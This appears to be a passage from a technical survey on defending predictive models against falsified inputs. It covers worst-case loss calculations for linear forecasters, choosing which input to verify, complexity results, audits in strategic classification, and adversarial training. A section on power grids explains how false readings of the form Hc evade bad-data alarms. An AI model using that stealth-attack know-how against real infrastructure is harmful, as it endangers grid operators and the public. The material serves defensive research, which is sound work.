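The paper's running example is a forecaster that uses the stock prices of Wednesday and Thursday to predict those of Friday and Saturday. Friday's forecast is 1.5 times Thursday's price minus Wednesday's, and Saturday's is 1.5 times Friday's forecast minus Thursday's price. Substituting the first formula into the second gives −1.5 times Wednesday's price plus 1.25 times Thursday's. The matrix is therefore

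M = [[−1, 1.5], [−1.5, 1.25]]

with one row for each forecast and one column for each input. The loss is the sum of the squared changes in the two forecasts, and the squares of the attacker's two changes may add up to at most 1. V and G are then identity matrices, and the predictor needs only the singular values of M. Their squares are the eigenvalues of

MᵀM = [[3.25, −3.375], [−3.375, 3.8125]]

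which are 6.92 and 0.14. With no defence, the worst-case loss is 6.92. The attacker causes it by raising Wednesday's price by 0.68 and lowering Thursday's by 0.74, or the reverse. This lowers Friday's forecast by 1.78 and Saturday's by 1.94, and the squares of these shifts add up to 6.92. The power method gets there fast: starting from a change of 1 to Wednesday's price alone, two multiplications already give 0.68 and −0.74.

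An inspection removes one column of M. If the predictor verifies Wednesday's price, the attacker does best by changing Thursday's by 1, and the loss is the squared length of the second column. If the predictor verifies Thursday's price, the attacker changes Wednesday's by 1.

| Action | Worst attack (Wednesday, Thursday) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.68, −0.74) | 6.92 |
| Verify Wednesday | (0, 1) | 3.81 |
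| Verify Thursday | (1, 0) | 3.25 |

Inspecting Thursday's price is the better choice because it removes 53% of the worst-case loss, compared with 45% for Wednesday's. Either inspection removes about half the loss because the damage comes from the two lies together. Both forecasts depend on roughly the difference between the two prices, so an attacker who moves both in the same direction does almost no harm (the smaller eigenvalue, 0.14, is the loss from the least harmful mixture of the two lies). Moving the prices apart does nearly as much harm as the two separate lies added up, but she has to falsify both days to do this.

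The same calculation works for a partial defence. Suppose the predictor can make Thursday's price twice as hard to falsify, so that the attacker can change it by at most 0.5. The second entry on the diagonal of G becomes 2, and the worst-case loss falls to 4.14. This reduction is about three quarters of what full verification would achieve, and the partial defence might cost much less. The framework has no term for the cost of a defence, but with a finite list of actions the predictor can add each action's cost to its worst-case loss and compare the totals.

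All these figures assume that the attacker knows which day the predictor will verify. Alfeld and colleagues consider only fixed actions, for brevity, though they note that their methods extend to random ones. In this example chance helps a good deal. Suppose the predictor announces that it will verify Thursday with probability 54% and Wednesday with probability 46%, and draws the day only after the attacker has submitted her false prices. A lie about the verified day has no effect. Her expected damage is then

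0.54 × 3.25 × (Wednesday's change)² + 0.46 × 3.81 × (Thursday's change)²

and no permitted attack brings it above about 1.75, roughly half of what a fixed inspection of Thursday allows. The predictor can publish the odds without losing anything, but it has to keep the result of the draw from her until she has acted.

### Choosing between models

A predictor can also defend itself without restricting the attacker, by choosing a different model. If it has several candidates, it can compute the matrix M for each, find the worst-case loss in the same way and use the model whose worst-case loss is smallest. The order-2 model of the previous section, with weights 0.5 and −0.6, would have a worst-case loss of only 0.61 if it made the stock forecasts, because its weights are smaller.

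This extension needs more care than the paper suggests, because the loss doesn't measure a model's accuracy. It compares the model's forecast with the forecast it would have made from true data. A model that forecasts zero every day therefore has a worst-case loss of zero, since false data cannot change its forecast. Comparing models by worst-case loss makes sense if they are about equally accurate on true data, or if the predictor adds each model's ordinary error to its worst-case loss.

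### Other ways to measure loss

Forecasters often measure errors by the sum of the absolute deviations or by the largest single deviation, rather than by squares. The attacker may have a total budget for all her changes, like the commodity trader of the previous section, or a separate limit on each change, like the botnet owner. In each case the worst-case loss is an induced norm of M, which is the greatest size Mα can have when α has size at most 1. One norm measures the size of the changes α, and another measures the size of the damage Mα.

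Alfeld and colleagues point out that two such cases are easy, but they swap the two formulas. If the attacker has a total budget and the loss is the sum of absolute deviations (the 1-norm), the answer is the largest column sum of M, ignoring signs. Each column lists the effects of one input, so she does best to spend her whole budget on the input that does the most damage in total. If each change has its own limit and the loss is the largest deviation (the infinity-norm), the answer is the largest row sum, again ignoring signs. She picks one forecast and changes each input in whichever direction makes the effects on that forecast add up. The textbook chapter *Vector and matrix norms* suggests remembering that the ∞ sign lies flat like a row and the 1 stands upright like a column.

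The slip is easy to overlook in the stock example because the largest row sum and the largest column sum are both 2.75. In the previous section's forecasts for Wednesday to Friday, it would lead the predictor to verify the wrong day. Raising Monday's value by 1 shifts the three forecasts by a total of 1.11 in absolute value, and raising Tuesday's by 1 shifts them by 1.325. If the attacker has a total budget of 1, the predictor should verify Tuesday, which leaves a worst-case loss of 1.11. The swapped formula counts only the largest remaining shift in any single forecast, which is 0.6 if the predictor verifies Tuesday and 0.5 if it verifies Monday. The predictor would therefore verify Monday, leaving a worst-case loss of 1.325.

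*A top nine list* (Lewis, 2023) proves the correct formulas for all nine combinations of these three limits and three losses. In the table, sums use the absolute values of the entries, and the length of a row or column is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Attacker's limit | Loss: sum of deviations | Loss: root of summed squares | Loss: largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the sum of her changes | Largest column sum | Length of longest column | Largest entry |
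| On the root of summed squares | NP-hard | Largest singular value | Length of longest row |
| On each change separately | NP-hard | NP-hard | Largest row sum |

Alfeld and colleagues were thus a little too pessimistic when they wrote that mismatched pairs often lead to intractable problems. Their example, a quadratic loss with linear constraints on the attacker, is hard if each of her changes has a separate limit but easy if the limit is on their total size.

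The best defence is also different when the attacker has a total budget. In the stock example with a budget of 1 and a quadratic loss, the attacker would spend her whole budget on changing Thursday's price and cause a loss of 3.81. Verifying Wednesday's price would not reduce this loss, because she was not going to change that price. Verifying Thursday's price reduces it to 3.25. The predictor gains only by verifying the most damaging input, and the second most damaging input then determines the maximum loss.

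### Where the calculation becomes too hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist (written P ≠ NP).

In the previous section, the attacker's problem was easy because she was looking for the bottom of a bowl. The predictor has to find the highest point the attacker can reach on the side of a bowl, which is harder because there may be many local high points. If each of the attacker's n changes has a separate limit, the highest point is always at one of the 2ⁿ corners of the feasible set, where every change is at its limit in one direction or the other. In the stock example with limits of 1, the loss is 0.31 at the corner where both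 prices rise and 13.81 at the corner where one rises and the other falls.

Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix p-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞*, show why there is probably no fast way to find the worst corner. They start from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Let each input of a linear predictor stand for a node, and let each output stand for a link and equal the difference between the inputs at its two ends. An attacker who can move every input by at most 1 moves some by +1 and the others by −1. The output for each link between the two groups then shifts by 2, which adds 4 to the squared loss, and the other outputs do not change. The worst-case loss is therefore four times the maximum cut, so a fast way to compute it would also solve the maximum cut problem,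 which is known to be NP-hard.

A close approximation of the maximum loss is also NP-hard to compute, but a rough one can be computed quickly. *Approximation algorithms for noncommutative CSPs* (2023) describes a method by Yurii Nesterov that always reaches at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the true maximum for a quadratic loss with separate limits. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (2014) proves that no fast method can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP. A predictor that relies on such estimates can be certain that one action is better than another only if the first action's estimated maximum loss is lower by a factor of more than 1.57.

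None of this matters for small problems. A forecaster that uses five past values has 32 corners to check, or 16 once mirror images are dropped. With 50 inputs, more than 500 trillion would remain even after dropping them. The proofs also concern matrices in general, and an autoregressive forecaster's matrix may be easier to deal with because a few weights determine it completely.

The problem can be hard even when the attacker's limit matches the predictor's loss. Hendrickx and Olshevsky also proved that the calculation is NP-hard when both add up the same power p of the absolute changes, for every rational p above 1 except 2. For example, if both use cubes instead of squares, Theorem 2 has no equivalent that a computer can evaluate quickly on large matrices.

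Verifying several inputs at once is also difficult because there are so many combinations to choose from. With 100 inputs, there are 100 ways to choose one but about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. In the simplest version of the game, where V and G are identity matrices, the predictor must choose which columns of M to leave unverified so that the largest singular value of the matrix they form is as small as possible. Ipsen and Saibaba (2025) prove in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard for a few columns* that this problem is NP-hard, and that even getting within 15% of the minimum is NP-hard. Their proof covers cases where the number of unverified inputs is at most a third of the number of outputs.

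A predictor that verifies the inputs that could each do the most damage alone may not get the lowest worst-case loss. Ipsen and Saibaba note that this kind of rule is easy to carry out and minimises the sum of the squared singular values, but the worst case depends on the largest one. Suppose two inputs each add 1 to the same forecast and a third adds 1.1 to another forecast. The third does the most damage alone, but verifying it lets the attacker combine the other two, for a worst-case loss of 2. Verifying one of the first two instead gives a worst-case loss of 1.21.

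### Predictors that are not linear

Theorem 1 applies to neural networks, but the simplification behind Theorem 2 does not. In a neural network, the damage from a lie depends on the true input, so the predictor has to search over both lies and true inputs. For some models, the damage has no upper limit. If a model squares its input, adding 1 changes the output by 3 when the true value is 1 and by 201 when it is 100, so the predictor must first decide which true values are plausible.

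For networks, the nearest equivalent of the largest singular value is the Lipschitz constant, the greatest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Multiplying it by the size of the largest feasible lie gives an upper bound on the damage. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing the Lipschitz constant of such a network is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Under a standard conjecture about running times, going through these regions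 one by one is close to the best possible method.

The problem is easier for some networks. In a convex network, the output is a convex function of the inputs, meaning that its graph curves only upwards. Froese and colleagues show that a fast method exists for these networks when the size of a lie is measured by the sum of absolute changes, as it is for the total-budget attacker. When the size is measured by Euclidean distance, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds that the problem is hard for convex networks too.

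Recursive forecasting with a linear model can be written as a single matrix, but with neural networks, recursion makes the problem harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks only four units wide whose output becomes their next input. Approximating their worst output over a given number of steps is NP-hard, and if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can do it.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the Stackelberg game to systems that make a series of decisions and learn from rewards. Falsifying what such a system observes is the counterpart of a test-set attack on inputs. If the attacker can do this, finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard in general. If she can interfere only in other ways, such as by altering the system's actions, the system can efficiently compute a best defence within a broad class of strategies.

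A predictor that cannot compute its worst-case loss can often still compute an upper bound on it. Interval bound propagation, one of the faster methods that Froese and colleagues list, follows a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer to obtain a range that is certain to contain the output. The predictor can compute an upper bound on the loss for every action and choose the action with the lowest bound. No attacker in the feasible set can cause a loss above that bound, but if the bounds are loose, the predictor may miss a better action.

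## How much does inspecting one input help?

Verifying a single day's price can remove most of the harm an attacker could do to a market forecast, according to calculations for ten futures markets by Alfeld and colleagues (2017). Verification helps this much in these markets because one price determines almost the whole forecast. It helps less when several inputs share the influence, and simple rules for choosing which input to verify then often fail.

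### Ten futures markets

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Alfeld and colleagues used daily prices of contracts on gold, silver, platinum, palladium, natural gas, rough rice, the Russian ruble, Eurodollar deposits and two share indices, the Nasdaq 100 and Brazil's Ibovespa. For each market, they fitted an autoregressive model of order 5 to about a month of prices and used it to forecast the next seven days. The attacker's limit and the loss were the same as in the previous section's stock example, and the predictor could verify one of the five past days.

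They then used Theorem 2 to calculate the worst-case loss with and without an inspection. The best inspection lowered the loss by 78% for the ruble, the smallest reduction, and by more than 97% for silver, the largest. In every market, the best day to inspect was the most recent one, which also had the largest weight in the model. These percentage reductions don't depend on the attacker's reach.

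The percentage reductions depend on whether we square the shift in the forecasts. If we measure the greatest possible shift as an unsquared distance, the best inspection reduces it by about 53% for the ruble and 83% for silver.

Alfeld and colleagues also plotted the loss after inspecting a day at random, but gave no numbers. A short calculation shows that a random inspection removes at most 20% of the loss on average if the attacker knows the day before she acts. For the ruble, picking the right day removes 78%. Suppose the worst attack with no inspection changes day i by s_i, with the squares of the five changes summing to 1. If the predictor verifies day i, the attacker can still use the other four days to push the forecasts in the same direction, which gives her at least 1 − s_i² of the original loss. Inspecting day i therefore removes at most s_i² of the loss. These five fractions add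 up to 1, so they average 20%.

### Why the last day matters so much

Inspecting the last day removed 78% to 97% of the loss, so by the same limit, at least that share of the worst attack's squared size must have been in the last day.

Alfeld and colleagues do not explain this, but it is probably because market prices behave much like a random walk, a series whose next change is unpredictable. The best forecast of a random walk, at any distance ahead, is its latest value. All seven forecasts then equal the last price, and a lie of 1 about that price shifts each by 1, giving a worst-case loss of 7. Lies about the four earlier days have no effect, so verifying the last day cuts the loss from 7 to 0.

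The fitted models cannot have been exact random walks, or the reductions would all have been 100%. Suppose instead that the next forecast is 0.7 times the latest price plus 0.3 times the price before it. The worst-case loss over seven days is then 4.46, and verifying the latest price cuts it by 91%, to 0.40. The remaining loss is small because the earlier price has roughly 0.3 times the influence of the latest one, and the loss depends on the square of the influence, which makes the ratio about 0.09.

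A forecaster that predicts only the next day, as the plain average of the last five, gains much less. Verifying any one of those days reduces its worst-case loss by only a fifth, from 0.20 to 0.16.

| Forecaster | Loss with no inspection | Loss after the best inspection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last price for seven days | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Weights 0.7 and 0.3, seven days | 4.46 | 0.40 | 91% |
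| Average of five days, next day only | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |

The ten markets are therefore less varied evidence than they appear. Four are precious metals, and all ten probably show the same near-random-walk behaviour. Anyone using common sense would also have thought to check the latest price when inspecting a forecaster of such prices.

### When simple rules fail

The market results suggest inspecting either the day with the largest weight or the last day. The day with the largest weight has the most effect on the first forecast, which feeds into the later ones. The last day enters more of the forecasts directly than any other day does. The market results can't show which choice is better, because the last day always had the largest weight.

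Alfeld and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial models of order 5. They drew the five weights at random from a normal distribution and discarded any model that was not stationary. Inspecting the day with the largest weight was best in about 55% of the models, and inspecting the last day was best in about 49%. In about 24%, neither rule found the best day.

The largest-weight and last-day rules picked the same day in about 31% of the models, and that day was best in about 29% of all the models. A predictor can therefore be fairly confident when the rules agree. Based on the rounded figures, when they disagree, the largest-weight rule is right only about 38% of the time and the last-day rule about 29%.

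A model of order 2 is enough to make both rules fail. Suppose the model forecasts each price as 1.0 times the latest price minus 0.9 times the price before it, and uses Wednesday's and Thursday's prices to forecast Friday's and Saturday's. Raising Thursday's price by 1 raises Friday's forecast by 1. Saturday's forecast rises by only 0.1, because the effect through Friday's forecast (+1) and the direct effect of Thursday's price (−0.9) nearly cancel. Raising Wednesday's price by 1 lowers both forecasts by 0.9.

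With no inspection, the worst-case loss is 2.35. Verifying Thursday's price reduces it to 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, and verifying Wednesday's reduces it to 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. Under both rules, the predictor verifies Thursday's price, since Thursday is the last day and has the larger weight. The resulting worst-case loss is 60% higher than if the predictor had verified Wednesday's price.

To see how common such cases are, Alfeld and colleagues mapped the best day for models of order 2, with both weights running from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.01. The boundary between the two answers was curved, in a shape they compare to a bat's wings, and it changed with the number of forecast days. They doubted that any simple rule could always be right. For two forecast days, some algebra gives the boundary exactly. With θ_1 as the weight of the latest day (and not zero) and θ_2 as the weight of the day before, inspecting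 the latest day is better when

θ_1² > (θ_2 − 1)² − 2

In a stationary model of order 2, θ_2 lies between −1 and 1, so the earlier day can be the better choice only if θ_2 is below about −0.41. The counterexample meets this condition easily. The stock example from the previous section, with weights 1.5 and −1, narrowly fails the inequality, with 2.25 on the left and 2 on the right.

The 55% and 49% may make the rules look worse than they are. A choice counts as wrong even if the best day would have been only slightly better, and the paper does not report how much loss the wrong choices added. But a predictor with a linear model has little reason to use a rule, since the exact calculation is quick.

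### How far the result reaches

These reductions were calculated from the fitted models, and no attacker took part in the experiments. They describe only the worst case, though Alfeld and colleagues don't specify this in their abstract, where they write that the best action reduces the predictor's "loss". Inspecting the last day does nothing against an attacker who can falsify only earlier days. *Optimal Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Barford and Zhu, 2016), an earlier workshop paper, gives the same results for the markets and the same success rates for the two rules, so it is not an independent check.

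A month has only about 20 trading days, which is little data for estimating five weights, so another month might give different weights and a different reduction. The preference for the last day is probably more robust than the exact percentages, because it depends only on the last price dominating the forecast.

The calculation also assumes that the inspection is free and never fails. If a check of the last price caught a false price nine times out of ten, and the predictor then restored the true one, the expected loss in the random-walk example would be 0.7 instead of 0. The predictor may also have the least time to check the last price. An inspection can only compare a price with its source, so it will miss an attacker who moves the market by actually trading, because the price is recorded correctly even though the signal is false.

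In all these experiments, the attacker could change every day equally easily and every forecast mattered equally to the predictor. If the attacker in the stock example could move Thursday's price only half as far as Wednesday's, verifying Wednesday's price would leave a loss of 0.95, compared with 3.25 for verifying Thursday's, so Wednesday would become the best day to verify. The forecaster with weights 0.7 and 0.3 is less sensitive to such differences, and its last day remains the best one to inspect unless the attacker can move that day's value less than about a third as far as the previous day's.

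Choi and Alfeld, in *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression* (2025), criticise the field's habit of studying only this equal case. They consider linear models that predict several quantities at once and must build all the predictions from a few combinations of the inputs. They argue that in the equal case this simplification leaves the worst-case loss unchanged, because it preserves the largest singular value. In general, this also requires inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. When the predictor gives more weight to some quantities than others, the same simplification can make the worst case much better or much worse.

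Knowing the feasible set is probably the hardest requirement to meet. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) prove that, for linear models, an observed attack does not reveal any one of the attacker's goal, her beliefs about the model and her feasible set, even to a defender who already knows the other two. In the random-walk example, an attacker who can falsify all five days behaves the same as one who can falsify only the last, because falsifying the first four gains her nothing.

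Their simulations showed the same difficulty. They scored the defender's estimate of the feasible set from 0 (no better than its initial guess) to 1 (as good as knowing the truth). With linear models on artificial data, the score fell from 1.00 with two inputs to 0.17 with eight and 0.07 with sixteen, even though the defender had been given part of the answer. With models that included squares and products of the inputs, the score stayed close to 1, because attacks on such models vary with the true input and so reveal more.

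A defender may not need to infer the attacker correctly, however. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attackers and usually got about 90% to 100% of the improvement that knowing the real attacker would have given. These figures come mostly from tests where the defender was inferring the attacker's beliefs about the model. An inspector needs to know what the attacker can change, and in the tests of that, even perfect knowledge barely improved the defence, so there was almost no improvement to measure against. The method also needs the true inputs alongside the false ones, while the 2017 predictor sees only the false ones. An inspection that catches a lie reveals a true value, but only for the input inspected.

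### Forecasters that are not linear

The 2017 paper left nonlinear predictors to future work. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) considers one, a neural forecaster called Spacetime. A state space model keeps a running summary of the past, updates it with each new value and computes its forecasts from that summary. Spacetime stacks several such models with nonlinear steps between them.

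Anand and Pappas also set up a Stackelberg game, but in theirs the forecaster chooses the model's parameters instead of an input to verify. The attacker has no fixed budget and may change the inputs by any amount that does not set off an alarm for suspicious data or large forecast errors. The forecaster defends the model with adversarial training, which means computing strong attacks on it and then training it further on the attacked inputs paired with the correct answers.

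The paper tests this defence on one customer's hourly electricity use, using the past 84 hours to forecast the next 12. A model trained against attacks that evade an alarm had an average error of 0.35 per unit of attack size, compared with 0.39 for a model trained against attacks of limited size, which is the improvement of about 10% that the paper reports. Before dividing by attack size, the first model's error was higher, at 225 compared with 154, because it faced larger attacks. The paper doesn't report the original model's error under attack on these data, so it is unclear how much the training helps overall.

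On three other datasets, the paper does compare the model before and after adversarial training. Subtracting the ordinary error from the error under attack gives the error that the attack added.

| Data | Ordinary error, before and after training | Error added by the attack, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121, 0.0127 | 0.057, 0.053 |
| River flow | 10.62, 7.35 | 1.44, 2.75 |
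| US births | 379.1, 366.1 | 1.2, 1.1 |

The total error under attack fell in all three cases, but only the traffic model became noticeably more resistant. The river model became more accurate overall, although the attack added more error than before. The attack had hardly affected the births model to begin with.

The theory in the same paper is closer to the 2017 approach. If Spacetime has one layer on each side and its nonlinear steps do nothing, it reduces to a matrix, and its greatest possible shift is the largest singular value of that matrix, as in Theorem 2. Anand and Pappas use this to show which designs are fragile. If the model amplifies its forecasts when it feeds them back into itself, the harm can grow exponentially with the number of steps forecast. The random walk is the borderline case, since a change to the input neither grows nor fades, and each extra forecast day adds exactly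 1 to the worst-case loss.

Anand and Pappas do not test inspections, but they note that Spacetime responds almost linearly to small changes. A predictor could therefore measure the slope of each forecast with respect to each input at the data it received, put these slopes in a matrix and rank the inspections with Theorem 2. The ranking would have no guarantee against large lies.

Randomized smoothing does provide guarantees for nonlinear models. The predictor adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting forecasts:

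g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is normal noise with standard deviation σ

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) points out that smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, requires no retraining of the model f. Suppose a forecaster's output jumps from 0 to 100 when its single input passes 50. Changing an input of 49.9 to 50.1 then moves the forecast by 100. After smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 10, the same change moves it by only 0.8. Smoothing also blurs the forecast, so an unaltered input of 40 now gives 16 instead of 0. If a model's output stays within a range of width B, changing the input by c can move the smoothed output by at most about 0.4Bc/σ. In practice the predictor averages a limited number of samples, so this guarantee holds only with high probability.

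*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) develops guarantees of this kind around the smoothed model's own prediction, which the predictor can compute during live use. *TrajRS* (2026) instead certifies that forecasts of a pedestrian's path stay within a set distance of the true path. Because this requires knowing the true path, it seems better suited to testing a system beforehand than to live use.

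Smoothing would not have helped in the futures markets, because the noise averages to zero and a smoothed linear model gives the same forecasts as the original. The simple bound above also doesn't help a predictor choose which input to verify. If the attacker's limit is on the total size of her changes, she can still make a change of size c to the remaining inputs after an inspection, so the bound is the same whichever input the predictor picks.

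## What else can be done when inputs may be false?

An inspection prevents one particular lie without changing the model. Defenders have also tried punishing people who lie, securing enough sensors that an attacker can't tell a consistent lie, training models to withstand false inputs, and cleaning each input just before the model uses it. These methods differ in how well they have performed in tests and in who bears the burden of using them.

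### Making honesty pay

People who know how a model scores them may change whatever it measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with unread books. In the paper's game, the school publishes its rule, and each family then changes its features if the gain exceeds the cost. The school wants its decisions to be right for the families' original features. This is a Stackelberg game, like the 2017 one, but the defender's only move is to choose the rule.

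Suppose the school wants families that started with at least 50 books, a place is worth 1,000 dollars to every family, and a book costs 20 dollars. A family will buy up to 49 books to get a place, because 50 would cost as much as the place is worth. The school should therefore demand 99 books. Families that started with 50 will buy the other 49, but it won't be worthwhile for those that started with fewer, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wanted. However, deserving families bear the cost, and some have to buy 49 useless books.

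Finding such a rule is easy when the cost of a change is the price of the new state minus the price of the old one, as it is with books. Hardt and colleagues call this general type of cost separable. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method can find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are the same, which most researchers believe they are not. In experiments on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method was more accurate than a standard classifier once spammers did even a little gaming, and it stayed more accurate when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

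Audits help when people only report their features and could lie about them. An inspector who counted the parents' books would find nothing wrong, because the parents really own them. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) consider an agency that offers housing to every homeless applicant whose score passes a threshold. The score combines government records with the applicants' own answers, for example about drug use. The agency can audit a limited number of applicants, and anyone it catches lying loses the housing and pays a fine c, measured in multiples of what the housing is worth.

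An applicant who would score too low with honest answers gets nothing by telling the truth. If she lies and the agency audits her with probability φ, she can expect

(1 − φ) × 1 − φ × c = 1 − (1 + c)φ

Lying no longer benefits an applicant on average once φ reaches 1/(1 + c). The agency has to audit half of the doubtful applications if the fine equals the value of the housing, and a fifth if the fine is four times the value. If there is no fine, it has to audit all of them, because a liar has nothing to lose by trying.

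The agency should not audit people who cannot have gained by lying. Suppose 100 applicants pass the threshold and the agency can audit 20. If it chooses among all 100, it needs a fine of four times the value to deter lying. If government records already show that 60 of them would have passed whatever they answered, it can audit half of the other 40, and a fine equal to the value is enough. Estornell and colleagues prove that the best policy is to audit each of the remaining, "suspicious" applicants with equal probability. If the agency audited some successful claims less often than others, liars would make those claims.

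Working out who is suspicious can be NP-hard if the score and the possible answers are related in complicated ways. Finding the best audit policy is also harder when housing is scarce and goes to the k highest-scoring applicants, because each applicant's chances then depend on everybody else's answers. In that case it is NP-hard even with four applicants. A simple policy of spreading B audits evenly over the k winners still ensures that nobody gains by lying, as long as (1 + c)B/k is at least 1.

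Without audits, people have a reason to lie unless their answers have no effect on the score. Leaving the answers out is a serious loss if they are informative, and this is the main argument for auditing.

The insurance company from the first section could use either kind of check. If it verifies every applicant's accident record, applicants can still shift the prediction by 200 dollars by lying about their age. Suppose instead that it audits one applicant in five on both facts, and that a successful lie saves the applicant the full 500 dollars. A fine of 2,000 dollars on top of the correct premium then removes the incentive to lie about either fact. But the audits deter only people who weigh the risk of a fine against the saving, and only if the company can collect the fine from them. The worst-case guarantee of 2017 also covers attackers who can't be fined, such as an anonymous botnet owner.

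Estornell and colleagues prove their results but run no experiments. They assume that audits are never wrong, that applicants know the policy and calculate correctly, and that lying has no downside apart from the risk of an audit. The last assumption probably overstates how dishonest people are, so a real agency may need fewer audits than the formula gives.

### Securing meters on a power grid

Operators of power grids have a similar problem with sensors. They cannot see the state of the grid directly, so they estimate it from hundreds of meters that measure the power flowing through lines and junctions (called buses). Many of these readings travel over unencrypted connections. The usual approximation is

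z = Hx + e

where z is the column of readings, x holds the voltage phase angles at the buses, which determine the flows, H describes the layout of the grid, and e is measurement noise. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. If the leftover z − Hx̂ is too large, it concludes that some meter is faulty and raises an alarm.

The alarm catches an attacker who falsifies one meter, because that reading no longer agrees with the others. She can avoid it by adding a = Hc to the readings, for any c. The estimate then moves to x̂ + c, and the leftover becomes z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals the original z − Hx̂. The false readings describe a state that the grid could really be in, so the alarm doesn't go off. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) demonstrated such attacks in simulations and discussed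 the practical constraints that limit them.

Sandberg, Dán and colleagues (2011), in *Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimators in Electric Power Systems*, describe a trial on control-centre software at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. The attackers moved one reading away from its true value in steps of 50 megawatts. For errors of up to 150 megawatts, the software raised no alarm and its estimate followed the false value closely. At 200 megawatts, the software failed to produce an estimate, which an operator would presumably notice.

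If the operator secures a meter, for instance by encrypting its signal, the attacker needs a c for which Hc is zero at that meter. Each well-chosen meter removes one degree of freedom from c, so securing as many of them as there are unknown angles makes stealth attacks impossible. Dán and Sandberg (2010), in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, applied this to a standard test grid with 14 buses and 54 meters. One angle serves as the reference, so 13 are unknown, and the operator must secure at least 13 suitable meters to stop every stealth attack. If only 13 are secured and the protection of one fails, a stealth attack is possible again.

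An operator may not be able to afford to secure all 13 meters at once. Dán and Sandberg measure partial protection by the number of meters an attacker must falsify. Their algorithm finds the attacks that require falsifying the fewest meters, secures the meter that appears in the largest number of those attacks, and repeats this until the budget is spent. On the 14-bus grid, it reaches complete protection with 13 meters, so an operator who buys protection gradually pays no more than one who buys it all at once.

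Securing the first few meters achieves little, however. An attacker can compromise the unprotected grid by falsifying as few as four meters, and securing any of the other 50 doesn't change that. In the futures markets of the previous section, by contrast, verifying a single price removed most of the worst-case loss. On the grid, partial protection limits which readings the attacker can change but not by how much, because she can multiply any remaining stealth attack by any number, at least while the linear approximation holds.

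Securing whole sites is more efficient. Each bus has a remote terminal unit that collects and sends all its readings. On the 14-bus grid, securing the units at buses 2, 6, 7 and 9 is enough, but securing those at 2, 8, 10 and 13 instead leaves an attack possible through three other units. On a 118-bus grid, the same algorithm needed to secure 34 units, and attacks still took little effort until protection was almost complete.

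The time needed to find the cheapest complete protection rises quickly with the size of the grid. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) reports that an exact method may take days on a 300-bus grid, while a faster method finds a nearly optimal answer in seconds. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) also uses a fast greedy algorithm, which secures meters one at a time. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) comes closest to the 2017 framework. In it, the operator first secures some meters, then several attackers see which ones are secured and choose what to falsify.

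### Training a model to expect attacks

Some inputs have no independent record to check against. A spam filter, for instance, has only the message. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi and colleagues (2004) calculated how a spammer would alter a message to get past a given filter with the least effort, then adjusted the filter to expect those changes. But the spammer can respond to the new filter too. To deal with this, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) treated the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the filter's designer commits to a model chosen with the spammers' best response in mind. Their method covers linear classifiers and, as Hardt and colleagues note, measures the effort of a change by its squared length, which would not suit the books example.

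*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) considers an attacker who can delete up to K features from each input. For a linear classifier, the worst deletion is easy to find because it removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Globerson and Roweis trained the classifier to have the lowest error after such deletions, which they wrote as a convex problem with a single optimum.

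This kind of training spreads the weight over many features. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 3, and three suspicious words tend to occur together in spam. One version gives 6 points to the first word and none to the others, and another gives 2 points to each. A message with all three words scores 6 either way. If the spammer deletes one word, the first version's score can drop to 0, but the second version's score is still 4, so it still blocks the message.

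For neural networks, the standard method is adversarial training, which the previous section described for a forecaster. It looks for the parameters that minimise

average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

where x, y, δ and ε have the same meaning as in the first section and L is the loss. Since the developer can only approximate the inner maximum by running an attack, a weak attack in training produces a model that resists only weak attacks.

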